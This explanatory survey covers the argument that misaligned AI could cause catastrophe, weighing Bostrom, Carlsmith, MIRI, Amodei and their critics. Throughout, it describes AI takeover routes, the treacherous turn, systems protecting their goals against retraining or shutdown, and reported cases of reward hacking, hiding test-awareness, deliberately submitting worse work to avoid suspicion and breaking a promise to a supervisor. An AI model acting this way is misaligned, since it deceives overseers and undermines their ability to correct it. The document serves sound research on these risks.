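# Instrumental convergence and decisive strategic advantage: the argument from misaligned AI to catastrophe, and the steps its critics reject

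## The argument and its links

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims would find the same intermediate steps useful, such as surviving, gathering resources and gaining power. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Both ideas are part of the best-known argument that artificial intelligence could end human control of the future. The argument runs as follows. Developers find it hard to give an AI system the goals they want, so some powerful systems end up with wrong ones. Power is useful for many wrong goals, and a capable enough system can get it. Humans cannot stop the system, and the result is a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Philosophers and AI researchers have developed the argument since 2007, but they differ in what they assume and how sure they are of the conclusion.

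### Basic terms

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something the agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses tax returns as an example in *The Superintelligent Will*. Hardly anyone cares about filing taxes for its own sake, but people with all sorts of aims do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with those aims.

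An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that its developers did not intend and would not want. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes this from ordinary malfunction. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, it had the right objective but pursued it incompetently. Misaligned behaviour comes from the objective itself and can be highly competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to one giving a bad presentation. Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. The argument therefore requires goals that are wrong by a wide margin.

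An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, quoted on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), covers the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. This might include a future in which people live on with no prospect of ever running their own affairs again. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

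### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. It is meant to counter the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself which goals are worth having. In his deliberately silly examples, a superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) might have no final goal except to calculate the digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such a system would use its intelligence to find better ways of calculating or counting, and that work would not require it to ask whether its goal matters.

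The defence depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for effective plans can serve any goal. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the thesis is only about skill at planning, and the man could still be an excellent planner.

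David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support the thesis, since no amount of knowledge would then produce a new final goal. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom likewise argues that even if there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires.

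Bostrom allows for a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones developers will produce or how hard it is to instil a chosen one. Bostrom separately claims that a machine devoted to the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Orthogonality implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but showing that badly wrong goals are likely requires a further argument.

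### From Omohundro to Bostrom

The other half of the argument began with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk the following month, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated the point with a chess robot that he said would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Its designers gave it no goal except to play chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more chess, which is terrible by its own standard, so it will act to prevent that. More computing power would help it play, so it has reason to break into other machines and take what it needs.

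The robot example rests on an argument from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Other agents can exploit flaws of this kind, so a machine able to inspect and rewrite its own code has a reason to remove them in advance. Omohundro thought this would push the machine towards behaving like the rational agent of economic theory, which scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent also has a reason to protect its scoring rule, because a future version with different goals would work against its present ones.

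Bostrom's 2012 paper turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He credited Omohundro but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and a machine can pursue resources without craving them, just as people file tax returns without craving to do so. His main step was to combine convergence with orthogonality. Orthogonality implies that we can't assume a superintelligent system will care about people. Nor can we assume, given convergence, that it will leave people alone if its goal sounds harmless. A system that calculates pi, for example, has reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself, and humans are both physical resources and possible threats. It might cooperate for years if that produced the most digits, but it would stop as soon as it expected to produce more by destroying humanity.

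That gives a machine a motive, and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, adds the means. If a system already has a decisive strategic advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail. Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs the case starting from the claim that the first superintelligence could gain such an advantage by being first, and so could shape the whole future of life that began on Earth. According to the orthogonality thesis, its final goals could be utterly unlike ours, and according to the convergence thesis, it would probably have reason to gather resources without end. People are made of useful matter and depend on much more of it nearby, so the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that kill everyone. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, likewise starts his reconstruction from the claim that a single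 superintelligence could gain control of any resource on Earth, including humans.

Instrumental convergence is part of the reason one system would get so far ahead. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) explain in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that self-improvement is useful for nearly any goal, so an AI system as good as its makers at designing AI might rapidly make a series of improvements to itself. Humans would then be no more able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are to negotiate with humans.

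Bostrom also argues that developers cannot rely on testing a system before releasing it, because friendly and unfriendly systems alike have reason to behave well during a test. An unfriendly system would do best to hide its plans until it was too strong for anyone to resist. He calls the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn".

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's report, written at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, takes the argument apart into six premises. Each assumes that the earlier ones are true, which lets a doubter say exactly where the doubt lies. Carlsmith asks whether all six will come true by 2070, though he notes that the main arguments do not need any particular date. With the short labels that Thorstad gives them, they are:

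1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring real power (scientific research, say, or military strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
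4. Power-seeking: some of the deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects. Carlsmith's rough mark is more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If customers will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants a flammable table. Similarly, developers might end up with planning, strategically aware systems because those are the most useful, because the available training methods produce them, or because any sufficiently sophisticated system develops such abilities without anyone planning it. He puts the most weight on usefulness.

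He concentrates on power-seeking because, unlike other technical failures, it gives a system a reason to undermine every attempt at correction. A leaking reactor does dreadful damage, but the contamination does not try to spread or to defeat the clean-up crew. Similarly, an AI system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people step in.

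Carlsmith's argument differs most from Bostrom's in its fifth premise. In Bostrom's version, one system pulls ahead of all others and takes control. Carlsmith counts power-seeking in aggregate, across however many systems are involved, so his argument requires neither a sudden leap in ability nor a single dominant actor. Thousands of misaligned systems in different companies and ministries could each hold on to a little more control than anyone meant to give them, leaving people with no say in the world even though no single system dominated it. The objection that no AI project will ever outrun all the others therefore answers Bostrom but not Carlsmith. Carlsmith also drops Omohundro's picture of an agent that maximises a score. His planners may have muddled or changeable objectives, and several programs that do not plan individually can together form one planner.

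### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's version

Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise and concludes that the risk of catastrophe is serious but far from certain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that has worked on the problem for two decades, is much more pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* states that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls extinction the default consequence.

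MIRI's case has the same structure. MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, since computers have speed and memory that brains lack, and developers can increase both by adding chips. Superintelligent systems will pursue goals tenaciously, because solving long, difficult problems in a world full of obstacles requires tenacity. MIRI compares them to the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes but always keeps playing to win. Developers cannot reliably choose those goals. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would use the planet in ways people cannot survive, much as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without any ill will towards it.

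MIRI is more confident about three steps of the argument. It regards wrong goals as very likely under present training methods, whereas Carlsmith asks how much harder it is to achieve the right ones. It holds that most goals a system could end up with are incompatible with human life, so uncertainty about which one will emerge is not reassuring. It also expects humans to lose any contest. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people and never sleep, and it expects such a system to gain a decisive strategic advantage very quickly through better technology. It therefore calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leaders, made this case in a book in September 2025. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year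 Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) were giving away copies and calling for everyone to help.

### Six links

All these versions depend on somebody building capable systems that plan, which Carlsmith's first two premises cover. That was a bolder assumption in 2021, when Carlsmith judged that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2025, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents could automate software tasks that take hours. Most of the live disagreement is about what follows once such systems exist. Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking and disempowerment combine the questions of whether a system would try to take over (gain control of the world against the will of humans), whether it would be strong enough, and whether people could stop it. Separating those questions gives a chain of six links.

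1. Badly wrong goals: some powerful AI systems end up with goals far from what their developers intended. Whoever rejects this expects misalignment to stay mild, or developers to catch it before it matters.
2. Shared subgoals: a wide range of such goals leads systems to pursue survival, resources and power. Without this link, a system with a strange goal is only as dangerous as that particular goal.
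3. A decision to take over: some system judges that seizing control serves its goals better than the alternatives do. To deny this is to hold that a system could want more power and still find it better to trade, cooperate or leave humans in charge.
4. The advantage needed to succeed: one system, or several together, becomes strong enough to prevail over everyone else. If this is false, takeover attempts may happen and do damage, but they fail.
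5. Failure of containment: humans cannot keep the system's effects within limits or switch it off. Rejecting this link means that even a very capable system with bad intentions stays under human control.
6. Catastrophe: the loss of human control is permanent and destroys most of humanity's potential. Someone who rejects only this link accepts that AI systems may take over and thinks the future could still go well.

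## Why training might produce badly wrong goals

The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly capable system could have a terrible goal, but no developer sets out to build one. The first step of the argument therefore depends on a reason why developers who want a well-behaved system would get a badly behaved one. The usual reasons come from how developers train AI. They don't write a modern system's goals into its code. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then shape its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to do more of whatever scored well. If the model has goals at the end, they are a by-product of those adjustments.

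### Rewarding the wrong thing

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes with it. Reward misspecification is the mismatch between what earns a high score and what the developers wanted. Thorstad collects some small examples. One agent was scored on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Developers wanted another agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but scored it on the red brick's height, so it learned to stand the brick on its end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a similar failure in a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone several kinds of tumour, because running medical trials on the whole population is the fastest way to find a cure.

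Language models exploit loopholes too. According to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, current systems routinely write the expected test answers straight into their code, train on data meant for testing, and play down problems in their work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a deliberate attempt to produce such behaviour, using four games with loopholes, including chances for a model to tamper with its reward or to profit from evaluating itself. The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being instructed to.

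A habit of exploiting loopholes is not necessarily a goal, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might learn to mark difficult software tests as "skip" without reasoning about how anyone scores its work. Such a model is a nuisance, but it has no plan that would lead it to do anything worse.

### Learning the wrong lesson from the right reward

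A system can also develop wrong goals when the reward is exactly right. Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one, and the difference appears only in new situations. The standard example, from 2022, is an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The training levels had many chests and few keys, so picking up every key was always a good move. The agent came to collect keys for their own sake. In new levels with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

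Other cases have the same pattern. An agent trained where trees were abundant learned to chop them as fast as it could, and it stripped new environments bare. Another earned its reward by reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. None of these agents had become less competent. The key collector was good at collecting keys, but nothing in its training distinguished getting keys from opening chests.

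These agents were tiny by current standards, and developers could have corrected the mistakes easily. Moving the coin around during training, for example, would have penalised an agent that always ran right. The usual remedy for misgeneralization is to add situations where the intended goal and the mistaken one lead to different behaviour. But developers can do that only if they have thought of the mistaken goal and can find a situation where pursuing it lowers the score.

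### Failing to notice

Developers may fail to catch a wrong goal before release, because they cannot read goals off the billions of numbers inside a model, and its behaviour is an unreliable guide if the model can tell when it is being tested. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of the company's pre-release alignment evaluations as tests. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it no longer believed it was being evaluated, and its behaviour got worse.

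Reading a model's written reasoning is only partly helpful. OpenAI found that by the end of one training run aimed purely at capabilities, a model's reasoning about tests and graders had become very elaborate in some scenarios, and researchers found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. A model may also recognise a test correctly but misjudge what the testers want, for example by concluding that they will reward it for obeying a dangerous instruction.

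Some models also hide evidence. In one case Anthropic documented, a model called Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows that good-looking results can come from a process the model's developers would object to, though it does not show that the model had a dangerous long-term goal.

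### How wrong the goals must be

Everyone in this debate accepts that training goes wrong in these ways to some degree, but they disagree about how badly. Thorstad's example of a slightly excessive fondness for green tea is harmless, and so is an agent that hoards keys. He suggests two ways a system's goals could be wrong enough to support the argument. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, the system cares so much about some other goal that an achievable amount of that goal would outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

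A simple calculation separates the two. Let D be how bad the system considers human disempowerment, v the value it places on one unit of some goal, and n the number of extra units it would get by taking control. If success is certain, the system favors taking control when v × n is greater than D. Suppose the right value for D is a trillion. A medical system that values each cured patient at 1 but sets D at only 1,000 catastrophically underweights disempowerment, since it would take control for 1,001 extra cures. A different system might set D correctly at a trillion but value every new digit of pi at 1. People have already calculated more than a hundred trillion digits, so enough new digits to outweigh D are well within reach.

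Swamping requires the value to keep adding up. A system that valued the first million digits of pi and hardly valued the rest could never accumulate enough value to outweigh D. Underweighting doesn't have this requirement, because a system that places almost no weight on human control will give it up for any other goal it has, even an ordinary one.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce either error. He argues that Russell's cancer scenario assumes a superintelligent system will receive its goal as a crude formula and not understand what people mean by it. That might have been reasonable when developers had to write objectives in code, but language models understand a great deal about morality and human instructions. Thorstad told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed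 sensible strategies, and when he asked if it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused on the grounds that the purpose was to save lives and prevent suffering. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys and ignoring chests, since the game gave points for chests. He thinks that systems, like people, misgeneralize less when they learn from a wide range of situations, and that no known error is nearly as large as the argument requires.

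Defenders of the argument answer that understanding a value is different from being motivated by it, just as a confidence trickster can understand honesty well without being honest. This applies the orthogonality thesis to moral knowledge. A model can predict exactly what a decent person would say without having a decent person's motives. GPT-4o's replies therefore can't show that it has good values, because a model that only knew which answers people approve of would give the same replies.

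Højmark and colleagues give a small example of a model understanding an instruction without being motivated to follow it. They asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training for a random odd number. Stray text alongside the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model knew what "odd" meant and what the user wanted, but it reasoned that it should output an even number, disregarded the user and returned 4. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs.

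Still, Thorstad's point removes one of the oldest reasons for expecting disaster, which was that a machine would take a badly worded instruction literally. Developers can now describe what they want in ordinary language to a system that can interpret the words correctly. It is still unclear whether training gives the system the goals they describe.

### Amodei's objection

Amodei thinks the pessimists have the wrong picture of what a trained model is like. In his summary, they argue that developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them, so the model picks up a general tendency to seek power and eventually applies it to the real world. He regards this as a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. He says much of it rests on the hidden assumption that a model pursues one narrow, coherent goal and works out everything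 else as a means to that goal.

In his view, Anthropic's research suggests that models are much more complicated psychologically. During pre-training they absorb a vast range of humanlike motivations and characters, which he calls "personas", from the writing they learn to predict. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than install a completely new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model does not have to work out its methods from its goals. Anthropic tries to take advantage of this by training Claude on a document that describes the character and values the company hopes it will have and explains the reasons for them.

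If Amodei is right, current methods are unlikely to produce a model that values only the digits of pi. Errors in a model's values would be more like those found in people, and most people have some aversion to ruining everyone else's lives. A model would therefore be less likely to give human welfare catastrophically little weight, though this is far from impossible, because some human characters are dreadful.

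Amodei expects models to keep developing strange behaviours for many different reasons, some of them persistent and well organised, and some destructive. A model might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves extermination for how it treats animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. It might even have a power-hungry personality and enjoy domination for its own sake. None of these possibilities depends on a general law that intelligent systems seek power, so Amodei can consider misalignment a real risk while rejecting the claim that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles.

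Amodei gives an example from Anthropic's own training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it where cheating was possible. It cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. Cheating then no longer implied anything about its character. The episode supports Amodei's view that a model's self-image affects how it generalises. It also shows how a minor fault in training can lead to broader destructive behaviour, for reasons that would be hard to guess from the reward alone.

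The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had attacked a straw man. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the number of things a superintelligence wants "bears zero relevance to anything". Writers use the example of a machine that wants only paperclips because it is easy to explain. A machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would give the same result. It could still add up what each action would produce and choose the action with the best total.

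This answers the "single" part of Amodei's objection well, but not the "humanlike" part. A hundred goals are no safer than one if none of them gives much weight to human beings. But they are safer if one of them is a strong concern for people, and on Amodei's account human writing makes such a concern much more likely. After Yudkowsky's reply, the disagreement is therefore still about what Thorstad said it was, how much weight the trained system gives to keeping humans in charge.

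In his second reply, Mowshowitz accepts that "psychologically complex" is a fair description of current models, but he expects the complexity to disappear as models become more capable, because he sees it as a way of coping with limited ability. He says that people who become extremely good at something show the same change within their specialism. In his view, a sufficiently advanced system would act more or less optimally, whatever mixture of habits it started with.

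### Must capable agents maximise something?

Mowshowitz's prediction resembles a much older claim, that sufficiently capable agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

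An action with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of one worth nothing has an expected utility of 5, so a maximiser would prefer it to a guaranteed outcome worth 4. Calling an agent a maximiser means only that its choices fit this formula, whether or not it does the calculation.

The main support for this claim comes from coherence arguments. Omohundro's traveller, who goes round in circles between three cities, is a simple example. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which the traveller violates. Another is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The other two, continuity and independence, govern preferences between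 gambles. Defenders extend Omohundro's point to all four conditions. They argue that an agent that breaks any of them can end up worse off, so capable agents will satisfy them and behave as maximisers.

If this worked, Amodei's bundle of motives would be an early stage. The motives would settle into a single ranking with definite trade-offs between them, and any goal whose value kept growing as more of it was achieved could eventually outweigh the rest.

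In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the argument. He points out that the theorems show what follows if an agent meets the conditions, but do not show that an agent who breaks them must lose out. Showing that would require a further argument for each condition, and he thinks the argument for completeness fails.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo. It prefers the Rome trip to the same trip with £10 less spending money, but has no preference between that reduced trip and Oslo either. If the agent had been exactly indifferent between the original trips, losing £10 would have tipped it towards Oslo, so its preferences have a gap and completeness fails. A trader might try to exploit this by offering to swap Rome for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome with £10 less. Accepting both swaps would leave the agent with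 something worse than it had at the start. But it can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It can then accept Oslo and refuse the second swap, so it loses nothing even though its preferences still have a gap.

Adam Bales, another philosopher, also concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the argument from exploitation fails. He argues that an advanced system may well avoid exploitation, but that this doesn't mean it will act as if it were maximising expected utility. Thorstad cites Bales in noting that many arguments for power-seeking rest on the undefended assumption that AI systems have goals and optimise them.

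"Acting as if maximising" may also be too easy a condition to satisfy. If a utility function can range over complete histories of the world, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. Knowing that an agent maximises something therefore tells us very little about whether it will gather resources. We would also have to know that its utility depends on something simpler, such as how many paperclips exist.

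These objections refute the claim that capable agents are bound to become dangerous maximisers, but they do not show that training will avoid producing one. Carlsmith's version of the argument never relied on that claim, since his planners can have muddled objectives. We can only learn which goals training instils by studying trained systems.

### What reinforcement learning instils

The most direct evidence concerns models that aim for a good score, a less exotic wrong goal than calculating pi. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. This is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling a model that the grader rewards something different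 doesn't work well, because capable models may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. When GPT-5.5 was given a contrast between what the user wanted and what the grader rewarded, it treated the contrast as a test and sided with the user.

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by further training. They wrote large numbers of fake documents, in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, which treated some invented fact as true. One copy of a model learned from documents implying that the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and compared them:

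grader gap = (how often the feature appears when the grader likes it and the other party does not) − (how often it appears when their preferences are reversed)

With only one set of documents, the model might adopt a coding style simply because the documents mention it, or because it infers that users like the style too. Comparing the grader with another party reduces both problems. To check the measure, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's results favoured the party it was trained to please. The gap was also larger in a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, at 86 percentage points, than in the unmodified version, at 33.

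They then applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. Across fourteen coding evaluations, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more obedient to everyone.

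The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without the tool. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. The difference was much smaller for an early version, at 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the study, reports that the late model's reasoning often made the choice explicit.

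For the first link, this is evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a goal that developers did not intend, in a leading company's real training run. It is less clear how dangerous that goal is, because a model that seeks high scores behaves well whenever a competent grader is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues are concerned about situations where there is no competent grader, or where the grader no longer has any influence over the model. They also note that a model might seek reward only as a means, for example to stop developers from modifying it, and their measure cannot distinguish this from seeking reward for its own sake. In the extreme case, a model might try to seize control of the process that assigns reward. That would be a form of rapid swamping, but nothing in the o3 experiments comes near it, and o3 had not yet been through the safety training that companies give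 models before release.

The effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. A researcher writing as vigji repeated the experiment on it in December 2026, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* Training runs differ in length, in the tasks they include and in how easily a model can cheat, and any of these might explain the different result.

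Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, published in the same week, attempts to explain such differences. It offers a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and measurements would give researchers a common way to test them.

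An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, sets out a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose that on each attempt a model either reasons about what the grader wants or uses a trick specific to the task. Training makes the higher-scoring approach more common, and the model gets better at the approach it uses more. A trick for one kind of programming puzzle is little help with a medical question, so each trick improves mainly through practice on its own type of task. Working out what the grader wants is useful on every task, and practice on one can carry over to the others. With enough variety, reward-seeking can win even if it was very rare at the start. The post acknowledges that its simulations assume a lot, including that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and that the skill transfers between tasks at least as well as the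 tricks do. Reward-seeking can also win without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it fast enough to overtake the tricks.

The prediction counts against Thorstad's optimism about broad training. He is probably right that varied training corrects mistakes like collecting keys, because some of the tasks will penalise it. But a reward-seeking model that correctly works out what the grader rewards scores well on every task, so training never penalises its motive. If developers see it misbehave and train against the misbehaviour, it may only learn more about what they reward.

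Reinforcement learning might spread good behaviour too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used it to reward beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations from health, science and education. They wanted to know whether the good behaviour would extend to situations unlike those in training. Alignment benchmarks can only partly answer that question, because a skilled reward-seeker would also do well on many of them. A model's scores could rise because it has become more honest or because it has become better at recognising when honesty is rewarded. Applying the contrastive test to models trained this way would help distinguish the two explanations.

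## Why different goals might lead to the same subgoals

Bostrom's pi-calculating system would be dangerous because of the steps it took towards its goal, not because of the goal itself. He listed five things that would help with almost any final goal: survival, keeping the same goals, self-improvement, better technology and resources. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives nearly the same examples.

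Two systems with unrelated goals can illustrate why the list might hold so widely. One system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and the other's is to keep the Great Barrier Reef alive for as long as possible.

### Bostrom's list

Both systems have the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to avoid being switched off, because the pi system would calculate no more digits and the reef system couldn't respond to the next marine heatwave. But survival is only a means to their goals. If engineers offered to replace the reef system with a better one that had the same goal, it would have good reason to accept.

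A system would have reason to refuse to be replaced by one that cared about something else, such as tourist revenue. If engineers retrained a system that calculates digits of pi to calculate the square root of two instead, it might be just as capable, but it would produce no more digits of pi. Both systems therefore have a reason to protect their goals, and this reason can be stronger than their reason to survive. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, a system might gain by adopting goals that make other agents trust it, if those agents can see what its goals are.

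Self-improvement would help the pi system find faster algorithms and the reef system understand ocean chemistry. Better technology would give the pi system faster chips and the reef system corals that tolerate heat, and cheap energy would help both. Research takes time away from calculating pi or protecting coral, so these subgoals make sense when the system expects the improvement to make up for the lost time. That is more likely if the system has a long time to use the improvement.

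Acquiring resources is the subgoal that matters most to the argument about catastrophe. The pi system can turn matter and energy into computers, and the reef system can use them to run ships and laboratories. Sharadin explains in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* why it is tempting to think that more energy is always better. An agent with more than it can use directly can sell the rest and buy whatever it does need.

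Power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, covers all of these. It also includes control over people, which would help the reef system because people are warming the oceans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of explorers who find a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. They could conclude that a technologically advanced species had built it. Builders with many different goals would use superconducting cables, so the explorers could recognise the strategy without knowing what the machine was for.

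Sharadin points out that philosophers have long used the same idea to reach more optimistic conclusions. On one common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that people have limited abilities and will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they all have reason to want a world in which people help each other. John Rawls based part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which people would want whatever their idea of a good life. Bostrom's conclusion is much more pessimistic partly because Kant's argument depends on people needing one another, whereas a superintelligent system might not need anyone.

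### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom defines convergent subgoals as ones whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He adds that this implies they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad objects that this runs two claims together, because an agent can find something useful and still not go after it. He separates three claims of increasing strength:

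- *Goal Realization*: certain subgoals would increase the chances of success for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those subgoals.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power and the result would be an existential catastrophe.

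Thorstad says that although money would help him achieve many of his goals, he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He might bend these principles now and then, but he would not abandon them for a large sum. Most people want to be paid, but few are willing to rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks most people find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing, so the expectation of failure is not their only reason for not trying.

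The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest of the three claims. A system that gathered resources the way an ordinary company does might be a tough competitor, but it wouldn't end human control of the future. Thorstad finds that many authors define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that the other two claims follow.

Some defenders treat convergence as a fact about plans, arguing that most plans that achieve ambitious goals involve gaining power, whatever the psychology of the agent that makes them. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, rejects this in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He argues that nobody can predict a bad outcome without taking a position on how AI systems tend to choose among plans. There may be thousands of ways to fund a hospital by robbing banks, but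 that matters only if the person raising the money is willing to consider them. Turner doesn't claim that advanced AI is safe.

Defenders can better answer the bank example by arguing that a badly misaligned system may lack the values that restrain Thorstad. In the earlier calculation, Thorstad would give D, the badness of disempowering people, an enormous value. A system that cares only about pi would set D at zero, so any gain would favour taking control.

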